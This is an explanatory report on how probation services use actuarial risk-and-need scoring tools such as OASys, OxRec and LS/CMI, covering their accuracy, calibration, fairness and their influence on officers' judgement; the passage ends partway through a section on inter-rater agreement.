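# Automated risk and need assessment in probation and its effect on officers' judgement

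## Probation, risk and need, and what it would mean for a tool to displace judgement

Probation is the supervision of people who are serving a sentence in the community, or who have left prison with part of a sentence still to run. For several decades, employers have given probation officers (called probation practitioners in England and Wales) scoring tools. The officer answers a fixed set of questions about a person's record and circumstances, and a formula converts the answers into an estimate of how likely that person is to offend again. Many tools also list the problems that supervision should address, such as drug use or unemployment. Services in the Netherlands, England and Wales, the United States and Canada use these tools and tell officers to consider the result but make their own judgement, though it is not obvious that officers do so. An officer might accept the score outright,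 weigh it with other information, or fill in the form because it is compulsory and then do what they would have done anyway.

### What a probation officer decides

Probation officers often make their first decision about a person before sentencing. A court deciding between prison and a community sentence can ask for a pre-sentence report, in which the officer describes the offence and the person's circumstances, estimates the risk and recommends a sentence. The judge does not have to follow the recommendation.

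After sentencing or release from prison, the officer decides the level of supervision: how often the person reports, whether the officer visits them at home, and how much of the officer's limited time they get. A court or releasing authority usually imposes any further conditions, such as a curfew, drug testing or a ban on contacting a victim, often on the officer's advice. Officers also refer people to treatment, such as anger management courses or drug clinics. When someone breaks the conditions or starts to look dangerous, the officer can start the process of returning them to custody. In England and Wales, this is called "recall" and applies to people on licence after release. In the United States federal system, the officer reports the violation to a judge, who may revoke the supervision.

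Officers do not always make these judgements well. In *The quality of public protection work in probation*, Ball and Moore (2025) analysed 1,748 cases that inspectors had examined in England and Wales. The inspectors found that the supervision delivered effectively supported other people's safety in only 35 per cent of cases. Recurring faults included failures to ask the police about domestic abuse and too little critical thought about the information received. These officers already had a scoring tool, the Offender Assessment System (OASys), so the figure does not show how well they would have done without one.

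### Likelihood of reoffending and seriousness of harm

"Risk" in probation normally means the likelihood that a person will reoffend. A "need" is a changeable problem that is linked to offending and that supervision can address, which is narrower than the word's ordinary meaning. For example, a person may want help most with grief for a dead parent, but that grief would not count as a need if it has no bearing on whether they steal.

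Neither term covers how serious the next offence would be. A habitual shoplifter may be nearly certain to reoffend but very unlikely to injure anyone, while a man who threatens his former partner may have only a modest chance of being reconvicted of anything but a real chance of killing her. Officers in England and Wales therefore assign a separate rating themselves, the risk of serious harm level. OASys defines serious harm as an event that is life-threatening or traumatic and from which recovery will be difficult or impossible.

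The harm rating has four levels. "Low" means current evidence does not indicate a likelihood of serious harm. "Medium" means the person has the potential to cause it but is unlikely to do so unless something changes, such as losing their home or failing to take medication. "High" means the event could happen at any time and the impact would be serious. "Very high" means it is more likely than not to happen as soon as the opportunity arises. The impact is serious at both of the top levels, so they differ in imminence, and the harm rating therefore includes its own estimate of likelihood. The officer must also specify who is in danger: the public, a known adult, children, staff, other prisoners or the person themselves. In the inspectors' sample, 21 per cent of cases were low, 62 per cent medium and 17 per cent high or very high.

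Officers reach this level largely by structured professional judgement, which means they work through a set list of factors but decide the result themselves. They use statistical predictors of violent and serious reoffending as an aid. Domestic homicide shows why a service might hesitate to rely more heavily on those predictors. According to research that Ball and Moore cite, men who murder their partners are more likely to have a job and a stable life than men who murder other men, and they often have a history of violence towards partners that may never have led to a conviction. A steady job and a short criminal record both tend to lower a reoffending score. In such cases, the useful information may be in a police log that someone has to request.

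### From unaided judgement to the case plan

Criminologists commonly sort assessment methods into generations. The first is unaided judgement, in which the assessor chooses the facts, weighs them and makes an estimate from experience alone. Its early record was bad. In 1981 the American psychologist John Monahan reviewed the five studies then available on clinicians' predictions of violence and concluded that, at best, one in three predictions was accurate (recounted in Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues, 2021, *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*).

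Actuarial tools make up the second generation. They convert fixed-choice answers into a score using a set statistical rule. The early ones relied mostly on facts that cannot change, such as age at first conviction and number of previous offences. These facts are enough to rank people by risk, but they don't give the officer anything to help the person change. Third-generation tools added needs. The best known is the Level of Service Inventory–Revised, a Canadian instrument that covers work, family, friends, drug use and attitudes as well as criminal record. Because needs can change, a person's score can fall or rise between assessments.

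Fourth-generation tools tie the assessment to a case plan, so that each problem the officer records should lead to some work and a later review. The Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), a successor to the Canadian tool, has this design. England and Wales is moving further in the same direction. OASys dates from 2002, and its replacement, a digital service called Assessing Risks, Needs and Strengths (ARNS), was due to take over during 2026. McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Probation*, describe ARNS as a single system that produces risk assessments, risk management plans and sentence plans, supported by actuarial reoffending data.

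The justification for all this is the risk-need-responsivity model, which the Canadian psychologists Donald Andrews, James Bonta and Robert Hoge set out in 1990. It consists of three principles:

- **Risk:** the intensity of supervision and treatment should follow the likelihood of reoffending. People at high risk get the most. People at low risk should get little, partly to save money and partly because an intensive programme can harm them, by interrupting a job or by putting them in the company of more committed offenders.
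- **Need:** the work should aim at changeable problems that are linked to offending, rather than at whatever else is wrong in a person's life.
- **Responsivity:** the officer should deliver the work in a form the person can use. In general that means cognitive-behavioural methods, which train people to notice and change habits of thought, and in the individual case it means allowing for things like poor reading, mental illness or low motivation.

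Some treatment research fits the first principle. A 2024 review of programmes for sexual offending, which Ball and Moore summarise, reported a small overall effect and signs that the effect was larger for people at high and medium risk than for those at low risk.

The model depends on sorting people accurately by risk, since overestimating someone's risk gives them treatment they don't need and underestimating it withholds treatment they do need. It does not specify whether an officer or a formula should do the sorting. Its supporters looked for an answer in a dispute that psychologists had been having since the 1950s.

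### Clinical against statistical prediction

The dispute is about how a forecaster combines facts, not how they collect them. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, define the clinical method as human judgement based on informal contemplation, sometimes after discussion with colleagues. The mechanical method uses an equation or another fixed procedure. The term "clinical" is not limited to medicine, so a probation officer who reads a file and forms a view is using the clinical method. An interviewer's impressions can also go into an equation as ratings, so the inputs to a mechanical forecast may still involve a good deal of human judgement.

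The American psychologist Paul Meehl started the debate over clinical and mechanical prediction in 1954 with a review of 20 studies. In all but one, the mechanical method did about as well as the clinician or better. In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* and found mechanical prediction about 10 per cent more accurate on average. However, it substantially outperformed clinicians in only 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. According to Palo Alto University's *What do recent meta-analyses reveal about the comparison of structured professional judgment*, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues put the advantage at 13 per cent across 67 studies in 2006, and at 17 per cent for violent or criminal behaviour.

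These margins are modest. Ægisdóttir and colleagues called the evidence for statistical methods "not overwhelming", and they found a smaller gap where the clinicians knew the base rate, or how common the outcome was in the group as a whole. Neither review was mainly about offending. Viljoen and colleagues reported in 2021 that each contained ten or fewer studies of offending, and that those studies tested statistical models built for research rather than tools used in practice.

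The underlying studies had worse problems. Viljoen and colleagues traced 46 of them through nine earlier reviews. Thirty dated from the 1980s or before, and 41 had a high risk of bias. Only 15 looked at an explicit judgement of risk. Another 19 inferred the judgement from a legal decision, such as whether a patient was released, although judges also consider blame and how much room the jail has. Only 12 compared unaided judgement with an actual risk assessment tool on the same people. Most of the research models had never been tested on a new sample, which makes a formula look much more accurate than it is. One of the reviews reported an AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scores above a randomly chosen non-reoffender) of 0.89 on the data used to build the model and 0.71 on new data.

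A subtler problem is that the two sides were doing different jobs. Researchers produced all the structured ratings, for research purposes, whereas most of the unaided judgements came from working professionals who could act on them. Suppose an officer judges a man dangerous, sees him twice a week and finds him a hostel place, and he does not reoffend. The officer may have prevented an offence, but the data record the judgement as a wrong forecast. *Clinical judgement in violence risk assessment* argues that because clinicians train to manage risk, a forecasting contest does not adequately measure their skill. That is a fair objection about skill, but it is less help to a service deciding which new cases to see weekly, because that decision depends on a forecast.

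Better evidence has since favoured the tools. In *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) pooled 31 studies that directly compared tools with unaided judgement, covering 45,673 risk judgements. The tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and any offending significantly better, and this held after accounting for risk of bias. The claim that scores predict better than people on average now has reasonable support. But the comparison is between a tool's total score and a person without a tool. It doesn't cover a probation officer who can see the score and has the authority to depart from it. Such an officer may predict better or worse than either.

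### Four meanings of displacement

In 1998 the Canadian psychologist Vernon Quinsey and colleagues argued that actuarial methods should completely replace existing practice because clinical judgement would only contaminate them. Probation services instead combined these methods with officers' judgement, and so had to work out whether officers were still exercising it. People who say that a tool "displaces" judgement may mean any of four things.

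In the most familiar form of displacement, the officer has a view, sees the score, and drops the view. Psychologists describe two ways this can happen. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. Anchoring is the pull that a number seen first exerts on a later judgement, and it can affect even an officer who checks everything and sincerely believes they have made up their own mind. (First impressions of a person can also act as anchors, which is one reason to want a tool.) To detect either effect, a researcher needs to know what officers would decide without the score, either by recording the same officer's judgement beforehand or by using comparable officers who never see it. Movement towards the score is not sufficient evidence, because an officer who thought a woman low-risk may learn from it that most people with her record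 reoffend, and have good reason to revise the estimate. Wrong scores provide clearer evidence. If officers follow them as far as they follow right ones, despite having the contrary facts in front of them, they have given up their own view.

A rule can produce the same outcome without changing what any officer thinks. Policy may require intensive supervision for everyone who scores above a cut-off unless a manager signs an override, which is a recorded decision to depart from the tool's level. An officer may disagree with the score, say so to colleagues, and still supervise at that level because the paperwork for an exception takes an afternoon. The evidence for this is in policy documents, software settings and records of what happens to people who score one point either side of the cut-off, and no psychological experiment would detect it.

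Displacement can also occur earlier, while the officer is still gathering facts. A form with boxes for employment, housing and drug use directs the interview towards those topics. The officer may not record or pursue a remark about a frightened sister, because the form has no box for it. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing what officers ask, record and put in their plans with and without the form, on the same cases. They might instead find that the form widens the assessment. Viljoen and colleagues suggest that tools may make assessors consider a broader set of risk factors than they would have thought of alone, but note that nobody had adequately tested the idea.

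Finally, officers who have relied on a formula for ten years to combine information about a case may no longer be able to do it themselves when the formula is missing or plainly wrong. Showing this would require testing the same officers without the tool at the start and again years later, or comparing services that adopted a tool with similar ones that did not. It would also require evidence that officers had the skill in the first place. Practitioners seldom learn how their predictions turned out, which makes it hard to improve. Their judgements were also never purely their own. When Thornton, in *A risky business*, gave invented cases to focus groups of probation practitioners in six locations, assessments varied with the influence of middle managers, local practice and how much faith people had in the tools.

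Few studies have set out to collect evidence of these kinds. In *Behavioural Analytics in Policing*, a doctoral thesis on British police forces' scoring systems, Babuta complains that the few published evaluations of the newer tools deal almost exclusively with statistical validity and often neglect how people use the tools.

Probation services' computers log how often officers and tools agree. A high rate of agreement does not show that officers defer to the tool, or that the tool captures what good officers know. If an officer and a tool each put 20 per cent of people in the high category, with no connection between their choices, they will still agree on 68 per cent of cases. Real officers and tools look at much of the same material, above all criminal record, so they ought to agree more often than that even if the officer never sees the score. Officers can also influence the score by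 shading the answers they enter until it matches a view they have already formed. Where a rule fixes the final level, agreement may mean only that nobody applied for an exception. An officer whose judgement has narrowed may or may not agree with the tool, and a single rate of agreement cannot show whether anyone has lost skill.

Disagreement with the tool is not a reliable sign of independent judgement either. An officer who would have rated someone low-risk may see the tool's "very high" rating and settle on "high". The records would then show that the officer departed from the tool, even though the tool influenced the rating.

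## How a reoffending score is calculated and how accurate it is

The developers of the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool (OxRec) published its formula, so it is easy to follow how the tool turns answers into a result. Dutch probation officers used it from 2018 until the service paused it in 2026. It came from Sweden, where Fazel, Chang and colleagues studied 47,326 people who left prison between 2001 and 2009 for *The prediction of violent reoffending on release from prison* (2016). They used national registers to see who received a new conviction. They then fitted a statistical model to 37,100 of these people and tested it on the other 10,226, who lived in different parts of the country.

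The model is a Cox regression, which estimates how much each characteristic raises or lowers the rate at which people reoffend, holding the other characteristics constant. Each possible answer gets a fixed weight.

### From thirteen answers to a percentage

The officer answers 13 multiple-choice questions on screen. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security's report on its 2025 investigation of probation algorithms, lists the questions, which cover sex, age, time spent in detention, whether the current offence was violent, whether any earlier offence was violent, marital status, education, employment, income, the neighbourhood, alcohol misuse, drug misuse and mental health problems. The officer can copy some answers from a file, but others, such as whether someone's drinking amounts to misuse, require judgement.

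The software adds up the weights and puts the total into a formula. There are separate formulas for violent and for any reoffending, and for people leaving prison and people on probation. For any reoffending by someone on probation, the published version comes to this:

$$\text{risk} = 1 - S^{\exp(0.7741 \times (\text{total} - 0.0392))}$$

S is the share of people with a total very close to zero who would get through the period without a new conviction, which is 0.7347 for one year and 0.5612 for two. The exponential converts the total into a multiplier on that baseline rate of reoffending, so a positive total raises the risk and a negative one lowers it. The 0.0392 replaces a question about migration background, which the Dutch version omits. In the Swedish data, being an immigrant slightly lowered the predicted risk, and 30.75 per cent of the prisoners were immigrants, so the Dutch version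 applies 30.75 per cent of that weight to everyone.

Take an invented man, Daan, who is on probation for burglary and misuses drugs. Drug misuse carries a weight of 0.571 for any reoffending. Suppose that his other answers add up to −0.80, an assumed figure that puts him close to the Dutch probation average before anyone considers the drugs. The calculation for two years then runs as follows:

1. His total is −0.80 + 0.571 = −0.229.
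2. Subtracting 0.0392 gives −0.268, and multiplying by 0.7741 gives −0.208.
3. The exponential of −0.208 is about 0.813.
4. 0.5612 to the power of 0.813 is about 0.625, which is his estimated chance of not reoffending.
5. The estimated chance that he does reoffend is 1 − 0.625, or about 37 per cent.

According to *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, a two-year risk of any reoffending is low below 30 per cent, medium from 30 to 49 per cent, and high at 50 per cent or more. Daan is therefore in the medium category. Without the drug misuse, he would score 26 per cent and be in the low category. If he smokes cannabis at weekends and the officer isn't sure whether that counts as misuse, his category depends on how the officer interprets that one question.

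The tool has the same name in Sweden and the Netherlands, but a "high" risk of violent reoffending means something different in each country. In Sweden, the threshold for high risk was a predicted risk of 50 per cent. In the Netherlands, the medium band starts at 10 per cent and the high band at 30 per cent. The researchers who tested the tool in the Netherlands lowered the threshold after seeing the data, because the Swedish cut-offs did not divide the Dutch group usefully.

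### Ranking people and getting the percentage right

A risk score can be accurate in two ways, and a tool may be accurate in one but not the other. The first is how well it ranks people, which the AUC measures. For example, a tool might score six people, three of whom go on to reoffend. The three reoffenders were given scores of 60, 45 and 20 per cent, and the three non-reoffenders 50, 30 and 10 per cent. Pairing each reoffender with each non-reoffender gives nine pairs. The reoffender on 60 outscores all three non-reoffenders, the one on 45 outscores two and the one on 20 outscores one. The reoffender therefore has the higher score in six of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.67.

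Halving all six scores doesn't change their order, so the AUC is still 0.67. But the average prediction drops from 36 per cent to 18 per cent, and half of the group reoffended. The halved scores therefore have much worse calibration, which is the fit between predicted and actual reoffending rates. The usual check is to take, for example, 100 people with a predicted risk of 20 per cent and count how many reoffend. If only ten do, the tool has predicted twice the actual rate.

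Officers need both accurate ranking and good calibration. A manager who wants to give more attention to the 50 riskiest people on a caseload mainly needs the ranking. An officer who tells a judge that a man has a 37 per cent chance of reoffending relies on calibration, as does any service that defines its risk categories by fixed percentages.

### What changed when OxRec moved

In the Swedish test sample, the AUC for violent reoffending was 0.75 within one year and 0.76 within two. Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, then tested the tool on Dutch records from 2011 and 2012 of 9,072 people who had left prison and 6,329 on probation. The AUC for violent reoffending within two years was 0.68 in both groups. For any reoffending, it was 0.69 in the prison group and 0.67 in the probation group.

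The Dutch inspectors compare a one-year figure of 0.75 for Sweden with a two-year figure of 0.68 for the Netherlands. When both figures cover the same length of time, the drop is slightly larger, from 0.76 to 0.68. These figures mean that a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender about three times in four in Sweden and about two times in three in the Netherlands. The inspectors classify the Swedish figure as "reasonable" and the Dutch one as "limited".

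Part of the drop may come from the questions, because the Dutch definitions differ from the Swedish ones for 11 of the 13. For example, the Swedish researchers had specialists' diagnoses of alcohol use disorder, while the Dutch records had an item for "drinking a lot". The Dutch validation team therefore suggested that 0.68 might be a minimum, which better-defined questions could raise. That would require probation services to adopt the better definitions, which they do not seem to have done. The inspectors found in 2025 that officers were counting voluntary work and looking after children as employment, although the original model required paid work.

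Calibration was a bigger problem. In Sweden, 59 per cent of people leaving prison reoffended in some way within two years. The Dutch rate was 44 per cent after prison and 28 per cent on probation, so the Swedish formula predicted far too many offences. To correct this, the researchers replaced the baseline, S, with one that matched Dutch rates, then multiplied everyone's total by a single number (the 0.7741 in Daan's formula), which pulls the scores closer together.

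Daan's total of −0.229 produces a risk of 63 per cent in the original Swedish formula, which is well into the high band. The same total produces 47 per cent in the Dutch formula for people leaving prison and 37 per cent in the one for people on probation. The software therefore needs to pick the right formula, but the Dutch service's software picked the wrong one.

After recalibration, the predicted totals agreed with the observed ones. But neither step changed how the formula ranks people within the prison group or the probation group, so recalibration could not improve the AUC. The relative weights of the answers also stayed the same and still reflect Swedish prisoners of 2001 to 2009. The researchers could have estimated new weights from the Dutch data, but they wanted to test the tool rather than build another one, and the simpler correction had worked for the group as a whole.

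A formula can be accurate on average and still be wrong for particular groups of people. The Dutch records had no information on severe mental illness, such as psychosis, so the recalibrated violence formula treats everyone as though they do not have it. The inspectors point out that this makes the prediction too low for people who do. An officer assessing a man with psychosis therefore has reason to think his predicted risk is too low.

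Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, found the opposite calibration problem. Among 1,770 people released from prison to the Thames Valley, the actual risk was two to three times what OxRec predicted. Most of the gap probably comes from how they defined reoffending. The Swedish and Dutch studies counted convictions, but the English one also counted people whom the police suspected of violence. After recalibration, the predictions fitted well.

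Two-year results for violent reoffending in the different tests:

| Place and group | What counted as reoffending | Share who reoffended | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, leaving prison | Conviction | 21% | 0.76 |
| Netherlands, leaving prison | Conviction | 16% | 0.68 |
| Netherlands, on probation | Conviction | 11% | 0.68 |
| England, leaving prison | Conviction or police suspicion | 43% | 0.71 |

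All of these numbers measure what the authorities recorded, which leaves out some of what people did and, where suspicion counts, may include things they didn't do. The tool's developers took part in every test. *External validation of a risk assessment tool (OxRec) of violent reoffending*, by Dickson, Short and colleagues, describes a larger planned English test on people released between 2008 and 2021, with offence codes that match the Swedish definition. One of the developers is on that team too.

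### Errors at the cut-offs

An AUC summarises performance over every possible cut-off, but an officer works with two, so Fazel and colleagues also reported the tool's performance at the Dutch cut-offs. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people on probation, 280 of whom will reoffend within two years, the 30 per cent cut-off puts about 374 people in the medium band or above. Around 151 of them reoffend and 223 do not. The tool rates the other 626 as low-risk, and 129 of them reoffend. The tool does separate people by risk, since 40 per cent of those above the cut-off reoffend, compared with 21 per cent of those below it. However, most people above the cut-off do not reoffend, and nearly half of the reoffenders are below it.

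The 50 per cent threshold was of no use for people on probation, because very few of them had a predicted risk that high. On this evidence, the high category for general reoffending should have contained almost none of them. Among people leaving prison, a sizeable group had a predicted risk above the threshold. Sixty per cent of that group reoffended within two years, but half of all the reoffenders were below the threshold.

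Raising the cut-off reduces false alarms but misses more of the people who go on to reoffend. For violence after prison, the Dutch tool's 10 per cent cut-off flagged 91 per cent of those who went on to be violent, along with 68 per cent of those who did not. A 30 per cent cut-off flagged only 6 per cent of the non-violent group, but it also flagged only 12 per cent of the violent group. Which cut-off is preferable depends on what the service does to people above it, so no statistic can settle the choice. An offer of drug treatment does much less damage to someone wrongly classified than a longer time in custody.

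### OASys, LS/CMI and PCRA

OASys contains several predictors for different kinds of offence. Like OxRec, they are regression formulas that return a percentage. The oldest is the Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS), now called the All Reoffending Predictor, which uses age, sex and criminal record to estimate the chance of any proven reoffending. The OASys Violence Predictor (OVP) combines the criminal record with changeable problems such as drinking and poor temper control. The Risk of Serious Recidivism score (RSR), now called the Combined Serious Reoffending Predictor (CSRP), estimates the chance of a seriously harmful offence within two years.

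A person can therefore have three quite different percentages, and the officer has to compare each with its own average. Serious offences are rare, so someone with a CSRP score of only a few per cent may be much more dangerous than most of the caseload. Rarity also means that false alarms make up a larger share of the people flagged. Suppose 20 people in 1,000 will commit a serious offence, and a tool flags 70 per cent of them and 30 per cent of everyone else. It flags 14 people who will commit a serious offence and 294 who will not. For an offence that half the group will commit, a tool with the same rates would be correct for 70 per cent of the people it flagged.

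For this reason it helps to have separate results for each outcome. In its revalidation of the predictors, the Ministry of Justice (2024) reported separate results for all reoffending, violence and serious offences. It also separated people starting a sentence or supervision from the existing caseload. A caseload on any given day contains more people with long sentences, some of whom have already gone a year or two without offending. A formula that is accurate at the start of supervision may overestimate their risk. The revalidation followed a complaint from Beaudry and colleagues that the published results for OASys showed only how well it ranked people. A service that reports percentages to courts ought to publish calibration results too.

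To score the Canadian LS/CMI, the officer marks 43 items as 0 or 1 and adds them up, without a regression formula. The items come under eight headings: criminal history, education and employment, family, leisure, companions, alcohol and drugs, attitudes, and antisocial pattern. A total of 0 to 4 is very low risk, 5 to 10 low, 11 to 19 medium, 20 to 29 high, and 30 or more very high. An earlier conviction adds one point, as does poor use of spare time. Anyone can check the sum by hand, and the officer can see from the headings where the points came from and what to work on. The total is not a probability, so to know how often people with 15 points reoffend, the officer needs a table from a comparable group. A table from Ontario may not be accurate in Scotland or Colorado.

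PCRA, the United States federal tool, also uses points. The officer scores 15 items for a total of up to 18 points. Most items are worth one point, but a long arrest record can add three and being 25 or younger adds two. The other items concern work and education, substance use, relationships and motivation to change. A score of up to 5 means low risk, 6 to 9 low to moderate, 10 to 12 moderate, and 13 or more high.

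Giving whole points to such different facts reduces accuracy less than one would expect. *Predicting Recidivism Risk Meets AI Act* (van Dijck, 2022) describes research by Jung and colleagues on 22 public datasets. Simple models with at most five inputs, and weights rounded to whole numbers between −3 and 3, reached an average AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.92 for a much more complex machine-learning method that used 38 inputs on average. Complexity seems to help even less in predicting reoffending. In a study by Dressel and Farid, COMPAS, a commercial tool that some American courts use, correctly classified about 65 per cent of people using 137 inputs. A model that used only age and the number of previous convictions got 67 per cent, and untrained members of the public who read short descriptions of the same people got 63 per cent.

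If two facts predict reoffending nearly as well as 137, there is little case for using long questionnaires for prediction. A tool may still need the extra questions to identify needs, which is the main purpose of most items in the LS/CMI and of much of OASys. Fazel and colleagues counted at least 76 items in the English system. OxRec is shorter and takes 10 to 15 minutes, but it gives the officer hardly any help with a plan, because at most four of its factors can change and these mostly concern addiction and mental health.

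The tools' accuracy figures are hard to compare. The Dutch validation cites four American field studies of the LS/CMI's predecessor, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised, with an AUC of 0.63, and presents OxRec's 0.68 as favourable by comparison. But the Swedish paper, which has the same lead author, warned against using AUCs to compare different tools. That warning seems right, because a tool tends to have a higher AUC in a group that mixes very low-risk and very high-risk people than in one where everybody is similar, and the American studies involved different people and outcomes. Only testing both tools on the same caseload would show which is more accurate there.

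### Accuracy across groups

An overall AUC mostly reflects accuracy for the largest group in the sample. Women made up 6 per cent of the Dutch prison sample and 12 per cent of the probation sample, so OxRec's AUC of 0.68 largely reflects its accuracy for men. OxRec's developers warned in 2016 that the tool might need restrictions for minority groups and juveniles, among others.

Research published by the Ministry of Justice in 2015 found that the OASys predictors ranked women more accurately than men, and white people more accurately than Black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity people. Part of such a gap can arise when one group contains a wider range of risk, which makes its members easier to rank, but the ethnic difference remained after the researchers allowed for this. An officer supervising a young Black man therefore had a less reliable ranking to work from than one supervising an older white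 woman, and the percentage on the screen would not have shown the difference.

Even a perfectly calibrated tool can have different error rates for different groups. Suppose a tool gives everyone a score of either 20 or 60 per cent, and people in each of two groups reoffend at the rate their score predicts. In group A, 50 out of 100 people score 60 per cent, compared with 20 out of 100 in group B, where fewer people reoffend. Among those who don't reoffend, 20 out of 60 people in group A (33 per cent) have the high score, three times the rate in group B, where 8 out of 72 do (11 per cent).

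van Dijck explains why no one can fix this with better statistics. The service could raise the cut-off for group A until the false alarms evened out, but then two people with the same score would get different treatment because of their group. Keeping one cut-off restores the uneven errors. As long as the groups have different recorded reoffending rates, the service has to choose. The recorded rates may themselves be part of the problem, because a group that the police watch more closely will collect more convictions for the same behaviour.

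Removing a characteristic from the formula does not necessarily make the scores fairer. A formula that leaves out sex will overestimate the risk of women, who reoffend less than men with similar records. A formula without ethnicity can still include factors correlated with it, which is the objection to OxRec's questions about income and neighbourhood.

### Whether OASys is artificial intelligence

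Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation, calls OASys an AI system that uses machine learning, but a 2026 paper from the Inspectorate of Probation for England and Wales says that OASys does not incorporate AI. According to Statewatch, the Ministry of Justice describes OASys as a combination of structured professional judgement and risk prediction algorithms, which fits either account.

The same disagreement exists in the Netherlands over OxRec, a tool whose workings are public. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* describes Cox regression as a machine-learning technique and OxRec as an AI system, but the probation service had concluded that OxRec was not an AI system. Van Dijck classes OxRec as a statistical approach, in which the researcher defines the patterns to look for, rather than machine learning, in which the computer finds them. He still thought it would count as AI under the broad definition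 in the European Union's draft law.

Everyone in the Dutch dispute agrees that a computer estimated the software's weights from past cases and that the weights have stayed fixed since then. They disagree about whether this is machine learning. A definition broad enough to include the software would also include most regression and the OASys predictors, while one that requires a system to find its own patterns or continue to learn would exclude both the software and the OASys predictors. The label has legal consequences, but it doesn't affect how accurate a score is or how an officer should treat it.

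### What a percentage says about one person

Daan's 37 per cent means that out of 100 people with the same score, about 37 are expected to reoffend within two years, but the score does not identify which ones. According to the Algorithm Register, Dutch officers learn in training that they are comparing an individual with the average for a group with similar characteristics. People with the same score may otherwise have little in common. One may be young and employed with a drug problem, and another may be older, unemployed and sober.

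Fazel and colleagues say that OxRec has low predictive accuracy for individuals, and compare it with the calculators doctors use for heart disease. A doctor may prescribe statins to everyone with a 10 per cent risk of a heart attack, although up to 90 per cent of them would not have had one in the period. This is acceptable because the pills are cheap and mostly harmless. By the same reasoning, the researchers favour using the score to offer treatment but reject using it to justify preventive detention.

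The group rate is still relevant to Daan, because an officer who knew only his 13 answers could make no better estimate than 37 per cent. But officers usually know more. OxRec's questions cover whether any earlier offence was violent, but not how many convictions there are, so a man with one previous burglary and a man with 20 can get identical scores. The number of previous convictions is among the best predictors, so an officer who sees 20 burglaries in the file has good reason to put the risk above the tool's figure. The questions also don't cover threats or who might be in danger. OxRec's developers designed it to estimate risk at release from prison, so the score does not reflect that Daan started methadone treatment last month or lost his flat yesterday.

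Other reasons for departing from the score are weaker than they feel. If the officer moves Daan up to high because of his drug use, the officer counts it twice, because it already raised his score from 26 to 37 per cent. A frightening detail of the original offence may be little help in predicting another. Even with a sound reason, the officer must guess how far to depart from the score, because no table gives the reoffending rate for people with Daan's answers who are also one month into methadone treatment.

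## How officers fill in the assessment and whether they use the result

Daan's risk category depended on whether the officer counted his cannabis use as misuse. Officers make many such decisions before the software shows a result, so the score partly reflects their own judgement. An officer who thinks a score is wrong may be disagreeing with answers they entered themselves.

### From an interview to a rating

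The officer usually reads the person's file, including the criminal record and any earlier reports, and then interviews them. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Level of Service / Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI)*, a United States government profile of the Canadian tool, the assessment requires an interview and takes 20 to 30 minutes. *Reevaluating inter-rater reliability in offender risk assessment* (van der Knaap, Leenarts and colleagues, 2012) reports that the main Dutch assessment, the Recidive Inschattingsschalen (RISc), took four to five hours, including reading the file and discussing the results with a senior colleague.

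Attitudes are among the hardest things to rate. Idaho used a version of the Level of Service Inventory, and EPIC (2019), an American privacy organisation, published the state's score sheet. Four of its items cover whether the person supports crime, is unfavourable towards convention, has a poor attitude to the sentence, and has a poor attitude to supervision. The officer rates an item such as support for crime from 0 to 3. Under Idaho's scoring guide, which EPIC also published, 0 means a severe risk factor, 1 a risk factor, 2 a relatively satisfactory situation with some room for improvement, and 3 a strength. A 0 or 1 adds one point to the risk total, and a 2 adds nothing.

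In an invented case, a court has convicted Ryan of selling stolen phones. When the officer asks about the offence, he says that the shop was insured and nobody got hurt. He also says that he is sick of courts and wants to keep his warehouse job. Nebraska DHHS's *Attitudes/Orientation*, guidance for a similar item on a youth assessment, lists signs to look for, such as rationalising the offence, minimising it and blaming the victim. By that standard, the remark about insurance counts against Ryan. One officer could reasonably give him a 1, hearing an excuse that he still believes, while another could reasonably give him a 2, hearing an embarrassed man play down something he regrets.

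Suppose these officers are using the LS/CMI, which scores the item in the same way, and the rest of the form gives Ryan 19 points, the top of the medium band. The officer who chose 2 leaves him there, but the officer who chose 1 brings him to 20 points and makes him high-risk. A disagreement about whether his attitude is slightly bad or just about acceptable therefore changes his category. A rating of 0 describes a much worse attitude than a 1, but it would also have brought him to 20.

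The same attitude subtotal can also come from quite different problems. *A Latent Class Analysis of the Antisocial Attitudes Domain* examined the attitude items for 798 young people on probation in Canada, using the youth version of the LS/CMI. About 20 per cent had mainly antisocial attitudes, 9 per cent were mainly unwilling to engage with services, 19 per cent had both problems and 52 per cent had few problems of either kind. A boy who thinks stealing is fine and a boy who refuses to see a counsellor may have the same subtotal but need different plans. The items on cooperation are also awkward because officers are often rating how someone behaves towards them.

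Tools differ in how much officers' ratings can change the result. In England and Wales, an officer's rating of someone's drinking can change that person's score on the OASys Violence Predictor but not on the Offender Group Reconviction Scale.

### How far officers agree with each other

In *Assessing the Inter-rater Agreement of the Level of Service Inventory Revised*, Lowenkamp, Holsinger and colleagues tested how consistently staff scored the same case. At the end of three days of training, 167 staff from prisons and community supervision in a large western American state each read a written description of one man and scored all 54 items alone. The scores from 86 per cent of staff put him in the same risk category, while 11 per cent put him one category lower, 1 per cent two lower, and 2 per cent one higher.

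The officers had all read the same text. They agreed almost completely on his employment record but less on other items. Two-thirds marked him as having financial problems, while 22 per cent thought there was too little information to tell. Thirty-five per cent thought emotional problems severely interfered with his life and 65 per cent did not. Seventeen per cent marked support for crime as a risk factor and 82 per cent did not.

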